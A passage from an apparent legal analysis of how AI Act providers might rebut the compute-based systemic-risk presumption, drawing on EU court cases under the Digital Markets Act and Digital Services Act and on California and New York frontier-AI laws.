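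A model's score also depends on the compute spent at run time. Models often do better when they reason for longer before answering, so a provider could file the lowest score. Erben and colleagues exclude this compute from the training threshold because the people who use the model decide how much to spend. That is reasonable for a count of training operations, but a capability test has to specify a budget. The best budget is probably the highest setting the provider sells, with enough tokens for the model to finish. The tester should also record how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score is still rising steeply at the highest setting, a low result is weak evidence of what a customer who spent more could get.

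### Who should run the tests

A provider often files its notice before there is a model to test. Erben and colleagues recommend reporting when the developer commits its computing resources, again when training ends and again when the model is final. They also mention asking providers to predict test results in advance. If a provider forecasts 55% in its rebuttal and the finished model scores 80%, the Commission has good reason to reject the argument or reopen its decision.

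Once the model exists, the Commission can afford to check the results itself. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest excluding or shortening any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days. At those limits, six benchmarks would take one person 18 days and cost about $6,000, which is very little compared with the possible fines. The Commission could repeat every test in a contested case and still have time to try better prompts and tools.

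Access is the harder part, because anyone can download an open model but a closed one can only be tested with its provider's cooperation. Erben and colleagues also warn that the model under evaluation may differ from the one customers receive. The Commission should therefore test the model through the service customers use, as well as through any special access it gets. Outside evaluators could add expertise in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, but the Commission should choose them, because an evaluator that the provider hires to support an exemption has little reason to keep testing after the first low score.

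## How the same test has worked for digital gatekeepers

The European Commission's guidelines require an AI provider to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. That test comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that places special duties on "gatekeepers", the companies that run the largest digital platforms. For example, a gatekeeper for browsers must offer its users a list of rival browsers. Companies have been contesting the DMA's presumptions since July 2023, and the EU courts have ruled on several of the results. These cases are the best available evidence of how Article 52 of the AI Act might work.

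### Two stages instead of one

To be a gatekeeper, a company must meet all three of the non-numerical requirements in Article 3(1) of the DMA. Article 3(2) sets numerical thresholds for each requirement, and the Commission presumes that a company meets the requirement if it reaches them. The General Court (2024), the lower of the EU's two courts, lists these thresholds in its judgment on ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

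| Requirement | The Commission presumes it if |
|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market | it had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it provides the same service in at least three member states |
| It provides a core platform service, such as a search engine, browser or social network, that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users | the service had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
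| Its position is entrenched and durable, or soon will be | the service met both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years |

Because a gatekeeper must meet all three requirements, a company only needs to defeat one of the presumptions.

A company that reaches the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission. Under Article 3(5), it can attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, "exceptionally", it does not meet the requirements because of the circumstances in which the service operates. Article 52(2) of the AI Act is worded almost identically, but refers to the model's specific characteristics. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a legal commentary, describes three possible responses. The Commission can accept the arguments and not designate the service, reject them at once if they don't "manifestly call into question" the presumption,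 or open a market investigation to gather more evidence before deciding. According to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026), the Commission aims to finish such an investigation within five months.

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notify | Two months | Two weeks |
| Time for the Commission to respond | 45 working days | No deadline |
| Investigation stage | Yes | No |
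| Start of the duties | Six months after designation | When training compute passes the line |
| Source of the word "manifestly" | The law itself | The Commission's guidelines |

Under the DMA, the word "manifestly" therefore determines whether a company's arguments deserve a closer look, and a company that passes the test can still lose after the investigation. Under the AI guidelines, the same word sets the test for the whole contest. Passing it should release the model straight away, but a regulator that can't postpone the decision has reason to be strict. If a company submitted promising but incomplete evidence under the DMA, the Commission could spend five months filling the gaps. Under the AI Act, the Commission could still request information or evaluate the model, but it has no set procedure for doing so in a contest, and the provider has no right to insist on it.

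Under the DMA, a platform company has no duties while the Commission considers its arguments, so even a weak contest may gain it time. An AI provider gets no such delay, because it has to comply from the moment its model crosses the threshold. The number of DMA contests is therefore a poor guide to how many there will be under the AI Act.

Under Article 3(8) of the DMA, the Commission can designate a company that meets the three requirements but falls below the quantitative thresholds, based on factors such as size, network effects, data advantages and the difficulty of switching for users. It must first carry out a market investigation, which it aims to finish within twelve months. Designation under Annex XIII of the AI Act is similar but requires no investigation.

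### What the Commission decided

The first contests began in July 2023, when the DMA's notification duty took effect.

| Service | Position and procedure | The Commission's decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung's browser | Above the thresholds, no investigation | Accepted the rebuttal, September 2023 | About two months |
| Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service | Above, investigation from 5 September 2023 | Accepted the rebuttals, 12 February 2024 | 224 days from notice, including 160 days of investigation |
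| Apple's iMessage | Above, investigation from 5 September 2023 | Accepted the rebuttal, February 2024 | About seven months from notice |
| ByteDance's TikTok | Above, no investigation | Rejected the rebuttal, 5 September 2023 | 64 days from notice |
| Apple's iPadOS | Below, investigation from 5 September 2023 | Designated Apple, 29 April 2024 | Nearly eight months |
| Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure | Below, investigations from 18 November 2025 | Target date of 18 November 2026 | Twelve-month target |

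Wolters Kluwer notes that every company whose rebuttal the Commission investigated under the DMA avoided designation. The sample is small, but it suggests that the Commission opens an investigation only when it is already inclined to agree with the company. If so, the "manifestly" test has largely determined whether rebuttals succeed under the DMA too, and the AI Act's lack of a second stage may matter less than it appears to.

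The investigations still produced evidence that the companies couldn't easily have supplied themselves. In the Edge case, the Commission sent questions to rival browsers, website owners, and developers of extensions and web apps. According to PPC Land, fewer than a third of the business users and other participants considered Edge important or crucial. An AI provider could say that few companies depend on its model, but would have trouble getting its competitors' customers to confirm this.

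Edge and TikTok were both above the user thresholds, and their size relative to rivals explains much of the difference in their results. In December 2022, Edge had 5.8% of web page views in Europe, about a tenth of Chrome's 59%. TikTok had 125 million end users in the EU in 2022, and within a few years of its launch it had reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram.

An AI provider with a mediocre model is in a similar position to Microsoft, because it has passed an absolute threshold but is far behind the leaders. However, page views measure a browser's importance fairly directly, whereas compute is only a rough indicator of a model's capability. The provider would therefore need to use test results to compare its model with the leading ones.

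The two procedures for designating services below the thresholds concern rather different problems. The Commission found that iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users and only slightly too few end users. The user thresholds suit cloud services less well because one account can represent millions of users, as with AI models sold through an API.

### How plausible a rebuttal has to be

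ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and argued that TikTok should not be designated. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, ByteDance replied a week later, and the Commission designated ByteDance on 5 September. ByteDance sued to annul the decision, but the General Court dismissed the case on 17 July 2024. Its judgment remains the main authority on what "manifestly" means.

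ByteDance argued that evidence raising doubts about the presumptions should be enough to obtain a market investigation. The General Court disagreed. It inferred from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" that the standard of proof is high, and held that a company has to call the presumptions into question with a "high degree of plausibility".

The judgment also limits what evidence the Commission can demand. ByteDance complained that the Commission's decision was too strict in requiring "convincing" evidence. The court agreed that the Commission couldn't require evidence that rebutted a presumption once and for all. But it found that the Commission had used "convincing" only once, had not meant it that way, and had otherwise applied the right standard.

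This leaves a wide range between doubt and conclusive proof. The court's phrase could mean that a company must make it highly plausible that the presumption is open to question, or that the presumption is wrong. Evidence that is evenly balanced on whether a service is an important gateway would meet the first standard but not the second. ByteDance argues that a company only has to challenge the presumption at this stage, so on its view balanced evidence might be enough. The court's refusal to accept mere doubts suggests otherwise. In practice, a company probably has to show that the evidence against the presumption clearly outweighs the evidence for it, but does not have to remove all uncertainty.

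If the Commission and the courts apply this standard to AI models, a provider whose evidence is only slightly better than the Commission's would probably lose. A provider should win if its model trailed the leading models on a varied set of tests by more than the tests' margin of error, even if a few results suggested otherwise.

#### Evidence that isn't a number

The DMA's preamble directs the Commission to consider only evidence that directly relates to the quantitative thresholds. The General Court held that this doesn't limit a company to numerical evidence. One of the presumptions depends on how many years a service has met the user thresholds, and nobody could rebut it if the number of years were the only evidence allowed.

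The preamble excludes economic arguments meant to define a market or show that a company's conduct is efficient. The AI Act has no list of excluded arguments, but its test probably rules out similar ones. A provider might prove that its model would speed up medical research, for example, but that benefit would not make the model less capable or less dangerous.

The court gave more weight to TikTok's actual growth than to explanations of why it should have been weak. ByteDance argued that TikTok lacked the ecosystem of connected services that Meta has, that many of its users also used other platforms, and that rivals had copied its short videos. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance* (2024), the court found that TikTok had grown very rapidly despite these disadvantages and had strengthened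 its position after Meta and Google launched their copies. An AI provider can expect the same treatment if it argues that a small team or a limited data set must have produced a weak model, but the finished model scores close to the leaders.

#### An error that changed nothing

ByteDance did win one point, which was that its low EU turnover was relevant. Its market value was above the €75 billion threshold, but its EU turnover was below the €7.5 billion threshold. The Commission had dismissed the low turnover as irrelevant because a company only has to meet one of the two.

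The General Court held that this was an error of law. Turnover shows how much a company already makes from its EU users, while market value suggests how much it could soon make from them. Low turnover alone can't rebut the presumption, because the Commission would then have to establish both thresholds when the law requires only one. But a company can combine it with other evidence to show that it has only a limited presence in the EU, and that its market value therefore overstates its prospects there.

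The designation survived because an error leads to annulment only if it could have had a decisive effect on the outcome. ByteDance needed other evidence besides its turnover, and its other arguments about its impact on the EU market had failed. It had argued, for instance, that most of its value came from its Chinese business, but the court replied that ByteDance could use money earned in China to strengthen its position in Europe. ByteDance also claimed that cultural and regulatory barriers kept it from using its Asian businesses in the EU, but it had the burden of proof and didn't explain how TikTok had grown so fast despite those barriers.

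Both parts of this reasoning should apply to AI models, because they rest on general principles of EU law. Suppose the Commission refuses to consider a model's low programming scores because the model used five times the threshold compute. That would be an error if the scores were relevant to capability, but the decision would still stand if the provider's other results placed the model near the leaders. A provider can therefore overturn a decision on this ground only if the neglected evidence could have changed the result and the provider gave it to the Commission first. According to Wolters Kluwer, the court also held that a company can't raise new rebuttal arguments or evidence in court.

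The court was similarly forgiving about procedure. The Commission stated in its decision that ByteDance did have an ecosystem, but had not told the company this beforehand. The court found that the remaining grounds were enough to support the decision. The AI guidelines provide for a draft decision before any rejection, which should make such undisclosed findings rarer.

### The appeal over two words

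ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The Grand Chamber, a panel reserved for important cases, heard the appeal on 12 May 2026. The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) describes it as the first gatekeeper appeal to get that far.

ByteDance argued that Article 3(5) contains two tests and that the General Court had merged them. It said a company that wants the Commission to drop the matter outright must show that its case is exceptional, but a company that wants an investigation needs only arguments that are relevant to the presumption and backed by evidence, even if they might turn out to be wrong. *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status* (Crofts, 2026) summarises this as a claim that ByteDance only had to call its status into question, not disprove it. The Commission replied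 that Article 3(5) contains a single test.

Wolters Kluwer makes a practical argument in ByteDance's favor, that a company required to submit all its evidence at once can hardly know how much the Commission will want. But the judges questioned whether the two tests would lead to different results, a doubt repeated in the commentary. It interprets "manifestly" as requiring unmistakably clear evidence, which would be hard to provide under either test.

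The parties also disagreed about which companies the presumptions should cover. Courthouse News reported ByteDance's complaint that the Commission was applying a law meant for entrenched companies to fast-growing challengers. The Commission answered that the law was supposed to reach platforms before they became untouchable. This dispute is less likely under the AI Act, because Article 51 concerns what a model can do now. A provider whose model is well behind the leaders shouldn't fail to rebut the presumption because the company is improving quickly, although it may soon have to notify the Commission about its next model.

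#### The Advocate General's opinion

On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the court, recommended dismissing the appeal. He kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard, which he explained as meaning that a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling" and have no weakness that is easy to spot. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) gives a detailed and critical account of the opinion.

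Biondi did favor companies on when the Commission must investigate. Under Article 3(5), the Commission "may" open an investigation if a company's arguments are good enough, and at the hearing it claimed that it could choose whether to do so. On Biondi's reading, it can't reject such arguments without investigating them. Presumably it could still accept them at once, as it did with Samsung's browser.

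He also called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" unfortunate. This criticism may matter more for AI providers than for platforms, because Article 52 of the AI Act contains "exceptionally" but not "manifestly". If "exceptionally" raises the standard of proof, as the General Court thought, the high standard has a basis in the Act itself, and a provider would gain little by showing that the guidelines added "manifestly" without authority. If "exceptionally" adds little, the provider's objection is much stronger, because the high standard would then depend on "manifestly", which the legislature left out of Article 52.

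Another part of the opinion could hurt AI providers. Biondi concluded that a company must submit all its rebuttal material with its notification and can't add to it later. A platform can comply because it has at least three years of user data when it notifies. An AI provider often has only a forecast at that point, and the Commission could cite a judgment adopting this rule to refuse to consider results from the finished model. The Commission's FAQ on the AI Act is more generous, and it would be unfortunate if the Commission abandoned that position because of a rule designed for companies with a long track record.

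Schrepel mainly criticizes the standard for having almost no history. He searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance judgment. He contrasts the standard with ordinary EU competition law, in which the authority must prove an infringement and a company can put new evidence before the court. He accepts that this contrast reflects the design of the DMA, not a mistake in the opinion. The short history is the larger problem for AI providers, because they have few cases to show them how much evidence is enough.

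The opinion isn't binding, and it covers only some of ByteDance's arguments because the court asked Biondi to address only part of the appeal. The court had not issued a judgment by early December 2026.

### When a rival attacks a successful rebuttal

Microsoft persuaded the Commission that its Edge browser wasn't an important gateway. Opera Norway, which makes the competing Opera browser, challenged the decision in court because it wanted Microsoft to have to show Edge users a list of alternatives. The General Court dismissed the action on 2 September 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court upholds the Commission's decision not to designate Microsoft*, 2026).

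Opera first had to establish standing, the right to bring the case. A company that challenges a decision addressed to someone else must show that the decision concerns it directly and individually. The Commission objected that Opera had answered its questionnaire late and incompletely and had never claimed at the time that Edge was an important gateway. According to PPC Land, the court found Opera's answers thin but sufficient, because the DMA gives competitors no right to take part unless the Commission asks them. Opera also had a lot to lose, since it had about as many users as Edge and would probably have appeared on the list that designation would have required.

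On the merits, Opera argued that the Commission's comparison with other browsers was a disguised market definition, which the DMA's preamble excludes. The court held that the Commission had not defined a market and that a service's scale compared with its rivals is relevant to whether it is an important gateway. It also rejected the idea that a high absolute number of users should outweigh everything else. This is the most useful part of the judgment for an AI provider with an ordinary model, because it allows a comparison with competitors to outweigh a number above the threshold.

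Opera's evidence was stronger for Windows computers. Microsoft preinstalls Edge, pins it to the taskbar and has shown messages discouraging users from downloading a rival browser. But Edge had only 20% to 30% of browsing time on those machines, against 50% to 60% for Chrome. The court held that these advantages matter only to the extent that they work. Opera also argued that people need Edge to download another browser on a new computer, but Chrome and Firefox had evidently overcome that obstacle.

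Another ground for releasing Edge doesn't apply to AI. Edge relies on Blink, a browser engine that Microsoft can't change without approval from the project that runs it. The court accepted that this reduces Microsoft's control over how businesses reach their users. A company that builds its model on another developer's may also lack control over important parts of its own model, but this doesn't make the model less capable and might even make its risks harder to manage.

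#### Two routes and one duty to investigate

Opera also wanted the Commission to judge Microsoft's rebuttal against the longer list of factors in Article 3(8), including network effects and lock-in. The court kept the two procedures separate because Article 3(8) is for companies below the thresholds and the legislature had dropped an earlier proposal to use the same criteria for both.

By analogy, the Commission probably doesn't have to assess every criterion in Annex XIII when an AI provider contests the compute presumption. It could accept that a model has weak capabilities without first counting its business users. If the model turned out to be extremely popular, the Commission could consider designating it separately.

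The court did require the Commission to investigate carefully and impartially, and to consider relevant material that it has or could reasonably obtain. This duty comes from the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU's Charter, so it should also apply when an AI provider contests a presumption. If the Commission already held test results showing that a model was much weaker than its compute suggested, it couldn't ignore them just because the provider hadn't attached them. But the duty has limits, and Opera lost several points because it couldn't identify any specific material that the Commission had overlooked.

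#### Who could challenge an AI exemption

An AI company might follow Opera's example and sue when the Commission accepts a competitor's rebuttal, but its case for standing would be weaker. Opera lost the chance to appear on a list shown to Edge users. If the Commission takes a model out of the systemic-risk class, a rival loses no comparable benefit. The rival could complain that it must pay for risk assessments while its competitor doesn't, but many companies could say the same, which makes it harder to show individual concern. A safety organisation that feared the model would have no market position to rely on.

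Outsiders may also never learn that the Commission has accepted a rebuttal. The AI Act requires a public list of systemic-risk models, but Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to announce this decision. A provider will probably sue if the Commission wrongly rejects its arguments, but if the Commission wrongly accepts them, there may be nobody with both the knowledge and the standing to object. The courts would then seldom have the chance to correct the Commission for being too lenient.

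### Disputing the numbers themselves

On 3 June 2026 the General Court annulled the gatekeeper designation of Meta's Facebook Marketplace, where people and businesses advertise goods for sale, but upheld that of its messaging service, Messenger. Harneys' *EU Court partially annuls Meta's "gatekeeper" designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes Meta's challenge as the first successful one to a gatekeeper designation.

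At the end of July 2023, a few weeks before the Commission's decision, Meta limited the number of advertisements each Marketplace user could publish. *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace* (Bion, 2026) explains that this removed the criterion for identifying business users. The Commission relied only on data from the three previous years and didn't analyse what the change meant. The court therefore found an error of law and inadequate reasoning, and annulled the designation for Marketplace.

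Meta therefore won by disputing the facts underlying the presumption. The same approach may suit an AI provider near the threshold. It could dispute the compute estimate, which may legitimately be off by 30%, or deny that the model is general-purpose, instead of arguing that the model is weak. These arguments don't have to meet the "manifestly" test, because the presumption applies only once the underlying facts are established.

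The judgment also gives AI providers an argument about timing. The guidelines compare a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, but before the Commission decides, leading developers may release far better models, or the provider may abandon half of its planned training. The ruling on Marketplace suggests that the Commission should at least consider such changes and explain what difference they make. The Commission doesn't have to accept them at face value, and it shouldn't, since a company could otherwise alter its product just long enough to avoid designation.

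A company gains little by demanding an investigation without strong arguments, as Meta's case over Messenger shows. The General Court held that the Commission could rely on the thresholds without investigating first. According to Bellissens (2026), in *General Court partially annuls Meta's designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*, Messenger far exceeded the thresholds, had its own app and worked without an active Facebook account.

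Apple's cases concerned whether the versions of its App Store for different devices count as one service or several. Separate services would have had separate user counts, some of which might have been below the thresholds. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported that on 8 July 2026 the General Court treated them as a single service, because they all connect app developers with users. AI providers face a similar question when they release several versions of a model. Under the guidelines, the answer depends on how the provider developed the versions. A shared purpose wouldn't be enough to combine two models, since most chatbots have the same purpose.

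The court also held that Apple's actions over iMessage were inadmissible. SCL's *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA* (2026) reports that the Commission had classified iMessage as a core platform service but later decided not to designate Apple for it. Presumably Apple could not challenge the classification because it imposed no duties. An AI provider that wins its contest may likewise be unable to challenge a finding in the decision, such as a statement that its model is nearly as capable as the leading models. It might have to wait until the Commission relied on that finding to reopen the case.

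### Platforms outlast models

Meta's victory on Marketplace came almost three years after the designation and had little practical effect, because the Commission had already dropped the service in 2025, when its user numbers fell below the threshold (Republic World, *Meta Loses Challenge Against EU Gatekeeper Label for Messenger*, 2026). The AI Act's presumption can't lapse in this way, because a model's training compute never falls.

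Slow courts are also a bigger problem for AI providers than for digital gatekeepers. Digital Policy Alert's *General Court dismissed Apple's challenges to gatekeeper designation* (2026) dates Apple's first action to November 2023, so Apple waited more than two and a half years for a judgment. Opera waited about as long after the decision it opposed. TikTok, the App Store and Edge were still important products when the courts ruled. A language model that was unremarkable when its provider sued would probably have been replaced several times in that period.

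ByteDance had to drop some of its arguments to get a faster procedure, which produced a judgment eight months after it sued. It also asked the court to suspend the designation in the meantime, but the court refused in February 2024. An AI provider could try both, though even eight months is a long time in the commercial life of a model. For most providers, a court case would do more to clarify the rules for their next model than to free the current one from its designation.

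## Other triggers: fixed lines and self-declared exemptions

Microsoft kept its Edge browser out of the gatekeeper rules by showing that Edge mattered little even though it had crossed the user threshold. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a companion law to the Digital Markets Act, doesn't allow that kind of argument. It places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, even if the company can prove that its service is harmless.

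### Forty-five million users

The DSA calls these services "very large". Their providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. They must also pay for independent audits, offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, publish an archive of their advertisements, open some data to researchers and pay the Commission a supervisory fee.

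The user count is a proxy for risk, much as training compute is in the AI Act, but neither the provider nor the Commission can contest the inference. The Commission must designate a service once its six-month average reaches 45 million users, and it can't designate one with 44 million, however dangerous that service is.

Husovec (2024) defended this design before the EU courts on behalf of a free-expression group in *Statement in Intervention by Stichting “ARTICLE 19” in Technius v Commission*. He argued that nobody can foresee all the risks of a particular service, and that the company knows far more about them than the regulator does. The DSA therefore uses the number of users to decide who must look for risks, then adjusts the work to the risks found, so a service with few risks has little to mitigate.

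That answers much, but not all, of the complaint about over-inclusion, because the audit, the advertising archive and the fee apply to every very large service, including harmless ones.

#### ChatGPT joins the list

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Schumacher's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026) describes it as the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reported that the decision rested on OpenAI's own user figure, which is about three and a half times the threshold. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox on the same day, also on figures from the companies, and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* put the new total at 28 services. According to the European Commission's *Commission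 Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the three services have four months to comply, until January 2027.

Even so, the designation took about ten months. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains that it was unclear whether a service that composes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. A fixed threshold can't speed up that kind of decision. The protein model ESM3 raises the same difficulty under the AI Act.

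A company can also be in the top tier under the DSA but not under the AI Act, or the reverse. A chatbot with 50 million EU users would be in the DSA's top tier if it counted as a search engine, even if its model was trained with far less compute than the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A much more capable model with 100,000 specialist users would be in the AI Act's top tier but not the DSA's.

### Arguing about the count

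Companies that can't dispute the inference drawn from their user numbers have disputed the numbers instead. The DSA leaves ample room for this because it counts "active recipients", a term that covers anyone exposed to information on the platform. Garot (2026) explains in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that the Commission could have set a counting method in a delegated act but has not.

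The online fashion shop Zalando was the first to lose in court, in September 2025. It sells its own goods and hosts other sellers, and only hosting them makes it an online platform under the DSA. Zalando had more than 83 million monthly users but claimed that only about 30 million counted, based on the other sellers' share of sales. But its product pages often looked the same whoever the seller was, and it couldn't say which visitors had seen other sellers' information. According to the CJEU press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), the Commission could therefore treat all 83 million as exposed to it.

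That is very close to a rebuttable presumption about the basic fact. Zalando would have avoided designation if it had shown that a little over 38 million of its visitors never saw another seller's products, but it didn't have the data. A developer under a conclusive compute threshold could have the same problem if its records didn't separate the final training run from failed experiments, because a regulator might well count the compute from both.

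Zalando also complained that companies count users in different ways. The court noted that the minimum visit that counts can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. It accepted that some platforms may overestimate their users but, Garot reports, saw no harm in this because designation depends on a threshold, not an exact figure. That reasoning holds for a service with 83 million users, but not for one that really has 43 million and estimates 46 million, because it has the duties only as a result of the overestimate.

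#### Visitors who leave at once

The most recent ruling concerns Stripchat, an adult streaming site owned by the Cypriot company Technius. The Commission designated it in December 2023. Technius put its monthly EU users at 31.8 million, well below the designation threshold, while the Commission arrived at about 62 million. Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA* attributes the gap to "bounce" visits (someone opens the site and leaves almost immediately), which Technius had removed from its count and the Commission added back.

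Both sides used the same data from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb. Husovec argued that the Commission had accepted Technius's method and rejected only the discount, which had no basis in the DSA. In Zalando's case, the court had allowed platforms to leave out accidental visits that didn't expose anyone to content. A discount is therefore possible in principle, but removing almost half the audience requires good evidence that those visitors saw nothing. Technius needed to remove only 28% of the 62 million to fall below the DSA's threshold of 45 million.

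The General Court dismissed the action on 14 October 2026. The Commission had already ended Stripchat's designation on 27 May 2025. (The DSA releases a service after its user numbers have stayed below 45 million for a year.) *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports that Technius continued its case, arguing at a hearing in November 2025 that new data showed Stripchat should never have been designated. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) indicates that the court found the company still had an interest in a ruling. The judgment matters for the period before May 2025. Stripchat is no longer designated, so Punto Informatico can't be right that it must now meet the extra duties.

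Two other cases may reduce these disputes. Meta and TikTok challenged the supervisory fee, which also depends on the user count, and the General Court held that the Commission must set a single counting method in a delegated act. The court gave the Commission a year to do so, but the Commission has appealed, so companies near 45 million users may have to wait longer.

### Arguing about the line

Amazon instead conceded that its store had more than 45 million users and challenged the rule itself. It argued that marketplaces don't cause the risks the DSA is meant to reduce, so a fixed number interferes unjustifiably with the freedom to conduct a business, a right in the EU's Charter. It proposed less restrictive alternatives, including qualitative criteria and a presumption like the one in the Digital Markets Act. It added that so few platforms are large enough to qualify that the Commission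 could examine each one without much extra effort.

In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court agreed that the duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business but found the interference justified. It reasoned that marketplaces can spread illegal and dangerous products, and that the more users they have, the more people can buy those products. The court considered the alternatives only briefly. It noted that the Commission had rejected qualitative criteria when drafting the DSA because judging each case would create legal uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive, and that Amazon didn't deny the added time and expense.

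This is fairly weak support for fixed lines. The Commission's analysis, as the General Court describes it, concerned qualitative criteria, and the court did not ask how much delay a rebuttable presumption would add. The delay might have been short, since the Commission rejected TikTok's rebuttal under the Digital Markets Act 64 days after the company's notice. The court also applied a lenient test. Where the legislature has broad discretion, a measure fails only if it is manifestly inappropriate, so it can survive even if a milder option exists.

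Complaints about equal treatment also failed. The CJEU's *DSA* (2025), the press release on Amazon's case, reports that the court found the distinction by user numbers neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate, and that the legislature could treat marketplaces like other large platforms. Husovec acknowledges that any legislative threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because it has to be set somewhere.

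Technius also made a version of the harmlessness argument, saying that its site has no political discussions or echo chambers. Husovec replied that adult sites carry other risks, such as sexual images uploaded without the subject's consent, and that in any case the DSA doesn't let the Commission release a service above the threshold on the grounds that it is low-risk. Under the AI Act, Technius could at least have asked for a decision on that argument.

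All three companies whose challenges reached a judgment have lost. Garot records that the cases of two other adult sites, XNXX and XVideos, were removed from the court's register in February 2026, while Pornhub's is pending. Zalando and Amazon have both appealed (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Zalando still maintains that its curated shop poses no systemic risk (MLex, *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA*, 2025).

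These rulings offer some support for a conclusive compute threshold for AI, though it would be harder to defend than a threshold based on users. The court could infer directly from 45 million users that a large number of people would be exposed to illegal goods, whereas compute is much less closely related to harm.

### California and New York

The two main American state laws on advanced AI also use fixed lines. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 made most of it match California's law. Its requirements are due to start on 1 January 2027. In December 2025 the president ordered the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

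Both laws combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. In California, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The total includes operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

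In California, every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model on release and report serious safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

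The revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies, but revenue is a weak indicator of danger. A well-funded start-up that has sold almost nothing could train a model with 10^27 operations. It would have to report incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. A large company with a mediocre model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have the full set of duties.

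Neither company can change its legal position with evidence of how capable its model is. If California's attorney general sued the large company, the company could dispute the operations count or the revenue figure, both of which the state would have to prove, but it could not defend itself by showing that its model was weak. The start-up cannot be designated, because neither state lets a regulator add a particular model or developer to the class. DeepSeek-V3, which outscored GPT-4o in the 2025 capability trial, used about a thirtieth of the compute that would bring it under California's law.

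New York at first partly addressed this problem. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Such a clause reaches some capable models below the compute line without giving anybody discretion. But it works only if the regulator can find out that a model was distilled, and the developer may be the only one who knows.

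A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model is less likely to become regulated by accident in California than in the EU. SB 53 covers a developer only if the developer itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. So a bank that adapts a very large open model with a thousandth of that compute is not a frontier developer, and it doesn't need to know how much compute the original took.

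California also has no quick way to change its thresholds. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature then decides whether to act. In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold itself. California's department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are sensible criteria, and a numerical threshold meets all of them better than a judgement about capability does.

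A conclusive threshold is easier to accept in these laws because the duties it triggers are lighter. Developers in California largely write their own safety frameworks, so a developer with a harmless model can write a short framework.

### When the provider exempts itself

The AI Act contains a third design, which applies to AI systems rather than models. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams, scoring people's credit and assessing asylum claims. A system intended for one of these uses counts as high-risk, and its provider must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. But Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the provider makes that judgement itself.

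The exemption applies where the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a finished report.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. A tool that flags a teacher's unusually harsh marks would fit.
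- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

The self-declared exemption does not cover a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work, finances, health or behaviour. Profiling is a conclusive trigger, so such a system is always high-risk if its use is on the list.

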